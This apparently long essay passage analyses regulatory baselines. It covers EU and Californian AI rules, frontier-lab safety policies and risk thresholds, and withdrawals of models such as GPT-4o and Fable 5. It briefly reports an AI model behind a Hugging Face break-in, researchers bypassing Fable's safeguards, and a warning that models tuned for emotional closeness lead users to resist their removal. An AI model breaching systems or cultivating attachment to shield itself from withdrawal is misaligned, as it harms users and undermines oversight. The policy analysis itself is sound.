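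The loss of protection may also outlast the delay, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin, unless developers change them significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore avoid requirements it would have had to meet under the original dates.

There is a better argument for the delay. Postponing the requirements for 16 months is worthwhile if their costs would exceed their benefits during those months, even if the benefits would be greater afterwards. The European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for complying with the Act. Without them, companies would have had to guess, which would have raised costs, and some would have guessed wrong, which would have reduced the benefits. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. The realistic baseline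 for August 2026 was therefore a law that worked poorly, so people lost less from the delay than they would have if everything had been ready.

This argument requires at least a rough estimate of B. Someone could also object that the delay took no protection away, because the requirements had never applied. This objection uses the present as the baseline instead of the law's timetable, and by that baseline the delay also saved companies nothing, because they had never had to pay.

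Future assessments may have the same gap. The EEB's *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?*, from a federation of environmental groups, complains that the April 2026 plan doesn't systematically count the costs of inaction. Civic Space Watch's *EU* page says the plan also contains broad exemptions for urgent proposals, which could let the Commission skip impact assessments and public consultations. Kergueno and colleagues say that a single commissioner could grant an exemption from consultation. All three organisations want stricter procedures, but their concern has some basis, because the European Ombudsman had already found maladministration in how the Commission prepared an earlier package on corporate sustainability.

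American officials face a similar temptation. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it required the total added cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year to be "significantly less than zero". This limit applies only to costs, so the hypothetical testing rule would use up €40 million of an agency's allowance even though it prevented €60 million of damage, and repealing it would count as a €40 million saving.

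OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) confirms that agencies still have to consider both costs and benefits, including when they deregulate. But in October 2025 OMB sent them another memo, on speeding up deregulation. Stawasz, writing in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, criticised the memo's account of the benefits of repealing rules. He wrote that these benefits are typically just the costs of the rule. By the same logic, the costs of repeal are the benefits that people lose. Lewis, writing on the same blog, objected that the memo doesn't discuss those lost benefits at all.

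### California's automated decision rules

Mueller and the CEPS researchers were estimating the cost of the same proposal, but in California the estimate fell because the proposal changed. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules for businesses that use automated technology to make important decisions about people, for example about jobs, housing or loans. Businesses would have to tell people about the technology, explain how it worked and often let them opt out. The agency estimated that these rules would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. They were part of a larger package that also included cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments and would cost about $3.5 billion.

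Technology companies and business groups objected, as did some state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules and reduced its estimate of their first-year cost to $143 million. The new draft no longer covered technology that substantially helped a person to make a decision, only technology that replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. It also no longer applied to targeted advertising. The agency expected these changes to exempt 90 per cent of the businesses it had originally counted. It adopted the final rules that July, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

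The lower figure doesn't mean the agency had overestimated the cost of the first draft. A tenth of the businesses now bear about a sixth of the original cost (143/834 = 0.17), so the average cost is higher for the businesses still covered than for those excluded. That makes sense if the agency mostly excluded businesses that used the technology lightly.

The people those businesses make decisions about also lost rights. An applicant rejected by a manager who had read a computer's recommendation would have had rights under the first draft and may have none under the final rules. The benefits the agency quantified came mainly from preventing cybercrime, which has little to do with automated decisions, so its estimates showed the change saving $691 million with almost no loss of benefits. Some of the lost rights may have been worth little, since few people read privacy notices, but the estimates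 can't show whether the lost rights as a whole were worth more or less than $691 million.

The revision did show how much of the cost came from the agency's own choices. A privacy law that California voters approved in 2020 required the agency to write rules on automated decisions, so the agency could have blamed the law for much of the expense. Federal agencies can also blame a statute for costs they chose to impose. To prevent this, the 2023 version of OMB's guidance generally had them measure the first rule under a new statute against a world without that statute. Since the final California rules meet the same legal duty for $143 million, at least $691 million of the original estimate came from choices the law didn't require.

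The narrower rules are now the baseline for any later change. If the agency decided to restore the 2024 definition, its assessment would show a new cost of roughly $691 million a year initially. The assessment would still show almost no benefits unless the agency found a way to put a dollar value on people's rights over automated decisions.

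## Safety policies that compare each new model with the last

People judge each new AI model against the existing ones, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next. California's narrower rules on automated decisions likewise become part of the baseline for whatever follows them.

Safety policies that compare each new model with the last have no obvious earlier model to compare against instead, because capability rises through many releases and each is a small step from the one before. Few people would say, for instance, that AI became a different kind of thing between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Capability also changes between releases, when a company trains a model further or connects it to new tools.

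Large developers have written policies meant to identify when a model becomes dangerous. These policies typically name dangerous capabilities, require tests for them, and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

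### How four companies decide when to look again

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The equivalents at other companies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

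| Company and version | What triggers a new assessment | What the company measures risk against | If a rival releases a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | A regular cycle of reports, with updates in between for individual models | The total risk from all its deployed models | No general duty to pause while rivals continue |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Fixed thresholds, some of them defined by the tools of 2021 | May relax safeguards under certain conditions |
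| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first release of a frontier model, then meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Fixed levels of dangerous capability | May follow its own protocols only if others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Plans for a model that could match or exceed the most advanced ones | Whether the model would make possible a catastrophe that existing tools don't | No special clause, but the rival's model becomes an existing tool |

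OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It reassesses a minor update only if capability rises significantly and unexpectedly, so a series of modest, expected gains might not lead to a new assessment until the next major model.

Release is also a poor trigger for assessing models that do damage before release. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's framework did allow for an assessment during development if the company's forecasts suggested a severe risk. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't even monitoring this model, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

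OpenAI's policy of November 2026 partly fixes this by adding a review of both the model and its safeguards before staff may use the model outside its sealed research environment, and again before the public may use it. 日本時事新聞 explains that leaving the sealed environment matters because a model that staff use in their ordinary work can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. A model can therefore suddenly become much more dangerous without becoming more capable, and comparing its test scores with the previous model's would not reveal that.

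OpenAI is also working towards safety cases for its training runs, though in September it described them as an aspiration. Safety cases wouldn't automatically solve the problem of comparing each model with the last, because the company could use one to argue either that a system is safe or only that it is hardly more dangerous than one already approved.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a stricter rule. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outpaced the company's safety procedures. Training could continue without special justification until a model reached a level whose safeguards were not ready, and the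 company then had to stop until they were. Later versions of the policy kept this rule, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

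In April, Anthropic clarified in its record of changes that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic 2026). Any company is free to do that. The old rule went further by making stopping the default in some circumstances, but now someone at Anthropic has to make the case for it.

The executive's argument is serious, because if Anthropic stops and four rivals continue, the world still faces most of the danger and Anthropic loses money and influence. But each rival could make the same argument, so it explains why a commitment by one company achieves little but doesn't show that continuing is safe. Critics cared more about trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded such commitments were worthless.

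In exchange, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models together. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has been able to request an external review of these reports. The reports give outsiders more information than a statement that a model is below a threshold, but they don't commit Anthropic to any particular action if the total risk is high.

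### The case for marginal risk

Anthropic's reasoning about rivals resembles an argument that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues popularised in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Some people wanted governments to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they might help criminals, for instance to make biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues replied that a restriction can prevent only the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They called this added harm the marginal risk.

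To estimate the risk a model adds, researchers have to specify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and find evidence that the model increases the risk. They should then ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing emails to biological weapons, and found that most were too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

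An experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024 shows why the comparison matters. It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks involved in making a biological threat. Some could use only the internet, while the others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If OpenAI had tested only people with GPT-4, it might have attributed to the model what they could have found with a search engine.

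This reasoning is hard to fault for a single decision. If existing tools make nine attacks a year possible and a new model would raise that to ten, banning the model prevents one attack a year. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same approach in July 2024, when it advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

Companies have since applied the idea to their own safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the danger it creates is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. A company that underestimates its own model's marginal risk can profit from releasing a dangerous model, whereas a government's overestimate may lead it to restrict a harmless one.

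Another clause says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. This is a stronger excuse than the claim that someone else would build the same system anyway, because the rival has already released its model.

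Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 90 when a rival releases a similar model at 50. OpenAI could in principle drop to 51. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by dropping to 40, because the clause would require it to be more protective than OpenAI. The clause therefore prevents a race to the bottom among companies that all adopt it. But the least careful company would still set the standard for the others, because a newcomer without such a clause could release a model at 20, and everyone else could then move down to 21.

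### How small steps add up

The same problem arises even if nobody relaxes any safeguards. Suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 10 per cent riskier than the last. After ten releases, the risk has grown by a factor of:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

After 25 releases, the factor is almost 11. Each release followed the rule and no step looked large, but someone shown only the first and twenty-fifth models might well have rejected the twenty-fifth.

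The permitted risk rises faster when companies compare each new model with their rivals' models as well as their own. If four companies each release three models a year, and each model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the latest from any of them, the permitted risk roughly triples in a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). For a company that compared its models only with its own earlier ones, it would rise by 33 per cent (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

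Measurement error can hide small increases from one model to the next. If a company tests each model on a fresh set of 400 questions about dangerous biology, two models scoring around 50 per cent have to differ by about 7 percentage points before the company can be reasonably confident that the difference isn't due to chance. If every model scores 5 points higher than the last, the company can truthfully report five times in a row that it found no significant change, while the score climbs from 50 to 75 per cent. Comparing the latest model with the first would reveal the increase.

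Anthropic's policy of October 2024 avoided this mistake in one respect. It required a full assessment when a model had effectively used four times as much computing power as the last fully assessed model. If each of the next three releases used 1.6 times as much as the one before, the third would reach about 4.1 times the assessed model's total and trigger an assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model with the previous release instead, none of the three would have triggered one.

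Defenders of marginal risk can answer that defences also improve between releases. Software companies use a model that is good at hacking to find and repair faults in their own products, so the next model faces stronger defences. If each new model raises the risk by 10 per cent and better defences then cut it by 10 per cent, each release multiplies the risk by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and after ten releases it is about 10 per cent lower than at the start. Moving the comparison point is then harmless. This is plausible for software, which companies can repair quickly, but much less so for biological weapons, because vaccines and hospital capacity take years to build. In either case, the AI company would need evidence that defences had kept up.

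A constant risk can also be too high. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 9.6 per cent. A new model that left the annual risk at 1 per cent would have a marginal risk of zero.

### The self-torturer and the disappearing tuna

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it back down. Every week, another $10,000 for no noticeable extra pain seems a good bargain. Eventually he is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

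Each of the self-torturer's choices looks reasonable by itself, so it is hard to say where he went wrong. Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look worthwhile when he gets there. The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives AI companies much the same advice. It recommends that they specify risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards aren't in place.

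The comparison with AI is imperfect. Quinn's man can find out each week what the higher settings feel like before deciding, but nobody can try out a much more capable model without first building it. His pain is certain, whereas a risky model may never hurt anyone. He also bears the pain himself in return for the money, while an AI company gets the revenue from each step and strangers bear much of the risk, so the company has more reason than he does to continue.

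Quinn's self-torturer has the only dial. To resemble the AI industry, the story would need several people with dials connected to the same victim, each paid for their own turns. If one of them stopped at the planned setting, the others could keep turning, so the victim would be spared very little. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation for abandoning its commitment. Quinn's solution would still work if everyone with a dial agreed on a stopping point and checked that the others kept to it.

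Quinn's man remembers what it was like at 0. Daniel Pauly's short 1995 article *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* describes what happens when people don't remember. Each generation of fisheries scientists, Pauly wrote, treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses from there. When the next generation takes over, the stocks are smaller, and that becomes the new normal. Pauly mentions a colleague's grandfather who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got caught in his nets. Scientists who started work after the tuna had gone would not have counted them as missing.

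The comparison with fisheries fits people's expectations of AI better than it fits the records, because AI is too recent for a generation's memory of it to have been lost, and its developers keep far better records than fishermen did in the 1920s. An AI agent that could run commands on a company's computers would have alarmed many people in 2021, but companies now sell such agents as office software. The records can also become useless. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on an old test, the test can no longer show how much the models differ, and the early models have no scores on its replacement.

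Familiarity is sometimes a good guide, since some early fears have turned out to be exaggerated. The fisheries scientists Pauly described, by contrast, were measuring a real decline and missed most of it. Someone who is calmer about AI agents than they were in 2021 may have forgotten the danger or may have learned that it was smaller than it looked. To find out which, one would have to check whether the reasons for the original fear still hold.

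### Fixed dates, absolute thresholds and risk budgets

One remedy is to compare every new model with the same point in time. For biological and chemical weapons, the criterion in OpenAI's framework is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with "tools available in 2021", before chatbots were in wide use. For AI research, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

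A fixed rate like Anthropic's is useful because progress can speed up gradually. If the pace rises by 30 per cent each year, it never doubles from one year to the next, but after three years it is 2.2 times the original.

Old baselines become harder to use as they age. To measure a model against the tools of 2021, researchers need a comparison group without modern AI, and even ordinary search engines now provide AI-written answers. A fixed baseline can also lead to the wrong decision about whether to restrict a particular model. If anyone can download a free model that is just as dangerous, restricting a new one protects nobody, even if it is far more dangerous than the tools of 2021. Reporting both comparisons would make sense, since the one with 2021 shows how dangerous the situation has become and the one with existing models shows how much a company could improve it by acting alone.

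An absolute threshold describes what no model may do without special protection, regardless of what earlier models could do. OpenAI's most serious level for cyberattacks is one example. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The first test came in 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the level, because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

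The threshold had an effect. While OpenAI was assessing Astra, it paused some training and put its largest run on hold, and it then released the model with stronger safeguards. New monitoring increased the computing power it needed by about 20 per cent, according to Constantin. But by then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, because it said most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI itself set the threshold, decided when a model had reached it and specified the safeguards that would end the halt. It may have acted honestly, but a threshold that a company can revise when its own model reaches it is weaker than the stopping point Quinn had in mind.

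Someone also has to choose the number for an absolute threshold. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. The dollar thresholds differ at least a hundredfold.

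OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident of this. It also published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that month, having promised one at the launch of Opus 4.5 for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Because Opus 4.5 remains the reference point, small improvements over several models still trigger a report once they add up to a clear gain.

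OpenAI's late-November proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the limits would change as people become more confident about safety and as human capabilities grow, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If human capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, each new model would help raise the limit for the next.

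A cumulative risk budget would limit the total risk instead of the increase from each release. Suppose the first model brings a 1 per cent annual risk, every later release raises that risk by 10 per cent, and society will accept 2 per cent. A rule that allowed a 10 per cent increase each time would permit every release. A 2 per cent budget would permit the seventh further release, which brings the risk to 1.95 per cent, but the eighth would bring it to 2.14 per cent and so would have to wait for better defences or safeguards.

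Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to a hundredth of a percentage point, and people who disagree about whether the risk is negligible or overwhelming won't agree on how much of a risk budget is left. Someone would also have to divide a budget for the whole industry, or the first company to release a powerful model could use up everyone's share. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial step toward such a budget, since they add up the risk from one company's models. A budget may be more practical for things that regulators can count, such as serious security incidents per year.

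### Models that Europe already treats as safe

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk, the developer can skip some of the work, such as having outside experts evaluate the new model for that risk.

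The conditions are fairly strict. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant capability tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, but the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, which usually means comparing the new model with a model it built itself.

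A developer could still try to chain comparisons, showing that model B is similar to A, then that C is similar to B, and so on. The code makes this difficult by requiring the reference model to have gone through the full assessment process, including a report to the EU's AI Office. If "full" excludes models that took the shortcut, C has to be similar to A. The allowance for minor increases could then apply only once, rather than compounding from model to model.

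According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, companies must also consider at least every six months whether their reports on the most capable models need updating, and revise them if further training or new connections to other software increase the risk. These reviews cover changes made without a new release.

The code makes one generous exception, for models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025. Such a model can serve as a reference without having completed the full assessment, provided there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Regulators needed a starting point, and assessing every older model would have taken time. But these models are presumed safe because they were already on sale, much as the 2023 pause letter accepted GPT-4 because it already existed.

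## Withdrawing AI models that people already use

A model already on sale is harder to take away, because people used to it can say that losing it would harm them. Since 2023, a privacy regulator, an AI company and the US Commerce Department have each taken away a model or service that people were using, then let them have it back.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's main model until August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. It decided within 24 hours to bring GPT-4o back because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

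No regulator required OpenAI to justify removing GPT-4o, but users had to argue for its return, and their main argument was that they used it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. In 402 of them, or 27 per cent, people expressed a personal attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other posts described lost work. Their writers had learned the model's quirks and built procedures around its answers, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Because the posts came from protesters, they can't show how common either complaint was among all ChatGPT users.

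OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had earlier restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now had that warmth and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had delayed the withdrawal by six months because people were using the model, and it went ahead partly because few still were.

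The 0.1 per cent is weaker evidence of what people preferred than it may seem, because inertia could produce much the same figures whichever model they liked better. In early August 2025 most people got GPT-4o without choosing it. By January they got a newer model unless they paid for ChatGPT and picked the old one from a menu. ChatGPT also had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even a tiny share could have meant several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some were building their own versions.

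### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's findings: OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on that data, produced inaccurate information about people, and didn't check users' ages. The order took effect at once, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

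European data protection law requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so OpenAI bore the burden of proof. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine requirements and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven. These included a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. The decision doesn't mention anyone's reliance on ChatGPT. The Garante's baseline was the law in force, so ChatGPT's four months of popularity were irrelevant. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

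The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in 2026. According to PPC Land, the court did so on jurisdictional grounds and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

Italy's ban let economists measure what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. On an average day, about 2.4 per cent of users who listed an employer published a software release. The ban reduced this share by 1.2 percentage points among Italian users for two business days, after which it recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported this as a fall of about half in Italian programmers' output, but broader measures of output showed no statistically significant change.

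Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with a study of over 36,000 users. They compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Overall, they found no significant effect on output, but users became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or task) on a given day. Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something during the first two business days, and the effect then shrank. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them. However, the measure of experience was crude, based only on whether someone had opened their GitHub account before 2017.

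*Beyond Code* (2025) uses the same ban but follows 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the weeks after ChatGPT came back. It estimates that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by about 6 per cent. The studies suggest that losing ChatGPT in 2023 lowered programmers' productivity modestly or not at all. Many could get round the ban or use GitHub's own AI assistant. A ban today would probably lower productivity much more, because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents.

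### Anthropic's models after three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

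The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter had given no specific details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic therefore had to win back permission even though the government hadn't publicly explained its case.

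Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company brought the model back. It trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that this reset the market to "the same status quo" as before. That status quo included Fable, which had been on sale for only three days before it was withdrawn.

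Anthropic had objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number is a better measure of how many people could use Fable than of how much they had come to depend on it in three days. Anthropic's stronger argument was that withdrawing Fable removed very little risk, because its tests showed that several older models, including competitors' models, could find the same flaws.

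One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US. The Californian company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. Its complaint asserted a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, which it called "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

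Legion could have relied on the public version of Fable for three days at most. It may well have depended on Anthropic's models in general, but the others kept working. Legion also argued in its complaint that a company can't regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. This argument uses the trajectory baseline, because it concerns progress Legion expected to make. It is weaker than it sounds, since competitors who used Fable had lost access too.

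### How use turns a new model into the default

People take longer than three days to come to depend on a model. They first form habits, and then companies write software that sends requests to a particular model, adjust the software until the answers are reliable, and sign contracts promising customers a service that needs the model. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to reroute any tools connected to the withdrawn models and to record which substitute they used. A company that has never listed those connections may discover some of them only when they fail.

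Investment makes some people depend on AI models they never use. More than a billion people now use AI, and developers have committed to large investments because they expect that use to continue. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A long withdrawal of Anthropic's main products would therefore also hurt its suppliers, their lenders and the builders of its data centres.

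David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Manufacturers had designed engines to run on leaded fuel and oil companies had designed refineries to make it, so removing the lead meant changing both.

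Withdrawing Fable after three days caused fairly little disruption, but the evidence against it was one disputed report. The withdrawal also interrupted the search for better evidence by cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. By January 2026, families had sued OpenAI over suicides that they blamed on ChatGPT, so people knew far more about GPT-4o's possible dangers than at its launch. But some users had also come to regard GPT-4o as a friend by then, which made its withdrawal harder on them.

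Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that let them detect and correct mistakes easily, and to keep alternatives available, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. AI is easier to correct than lead in petrol in one respect, since a company can often switch its software to another model in days. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

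### What people would want in return for giving it up

Survey estimates of how much users would lose from a withdrawal depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a pilot survey that Cass Sunstein reports in *Valuing Facebook*, the median user would pay $1 for a month of Facebook but would want $59 to go without it for a month. The averages were about $7 and $75, a ratio of about ten.

Ordinary loss aversion can't fully explain a ratio of ten, which is far above the usual weights on losses. Sunstein suggests that some people were protesting against the idea of paying for something they had always had for free. Others may have had similar reasons for naming a high price to give it up.

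How much people want to be paid to give something up also depends on whether others keep it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A regulator who added up only the amounts students wanted for leaving alone would count a large loss from a withdrawal that many of them wanted. The same could be true of chatbots where people use them mainly to keep up with classmates or rival firms, though this is less likely where people use them just because they are helpful.

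The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that American users would want an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. With 82 million users, a month's withdrawal would cost about $8 billion. If users would pay only a tenth of that to keep access, as with Facebook, the cost would be $0.8 billion. The ratio may differ for generative AI, since many people already pay $20 a month for a chatbot.

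Economists usually ask how much money people would accept to give something up when they have a right to keep it, and how much they would pay for it when they don't. Citing the $98 as a reason against withdrawing AI therefore assumes that users are entitled to keep it. The $98 is also what people would accept to give up every generative AI tool, whereas GPT-4o's users immediately got another model, so they lost only the difference in value between the two, plus the trouble of switching.

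### When reliance is a good reason

A distinction from contract law helps separate these losses. Lon Fuller and William Perdue's *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936) describes two ways to compensate someone for a broken promise. Expectation damages put them where they would have been if the other party had kept the promise, while reliance damages put them where they would have been if nobody had made it.

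Suppose a design firm spends $6,000 adapting its work to a model and then gains $1,000 a month from using it. If the developer withdraws the model after three months, the firm is $3,000 worse off than if it had never used it. If the developer withdraws it after a year, the firm is $6,000 better off. The firm still loses $1,000 a month compared with keeping the model, but it has no reliance loss. Longer use can therefore weaken a claim based on reliance, unless users have given something up in the meantime. For example, if the firm has dismissed its illustrators, it may have to find and train new ones.

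The same test helps with personal attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the GPT-4o protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the model's successors were less capable. This account is too simple for people who had lost working tools. Even an emotional tie can involve reliance in the strict sense, since someone who stopped seeing a therapist because they had GPT-4o may be worse off without it than if they had never tried it. A person who merely liked its tone has lost something they valued, but they can't say that using it left them worse off.

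Users' grief still counts as a harm, and Cohen's defence of valuable things that already exist gives their attachment some weight of its own. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead people to oppose its removal. If a company can design a model to produce attachment, the strength of a protest is poor evidence that the model is good for the protesters.

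American administrative law requires agencies to consider how people have relied on a policy before changing it, but that reliance need not decide the outcome. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the Trump administration's decision to end DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work there. They had started degrees, careers and families in reliance on it. The government argued that the programme granted permission for only two years at a time and expressly conferred no rights. The Court accepted that this might weaken the reliance, but held by five votes to four that the Department of Homeland Security had acted unlawfully by not considering it. The department could have decided that other concerns mattered more, or allowed a longer wind-down.

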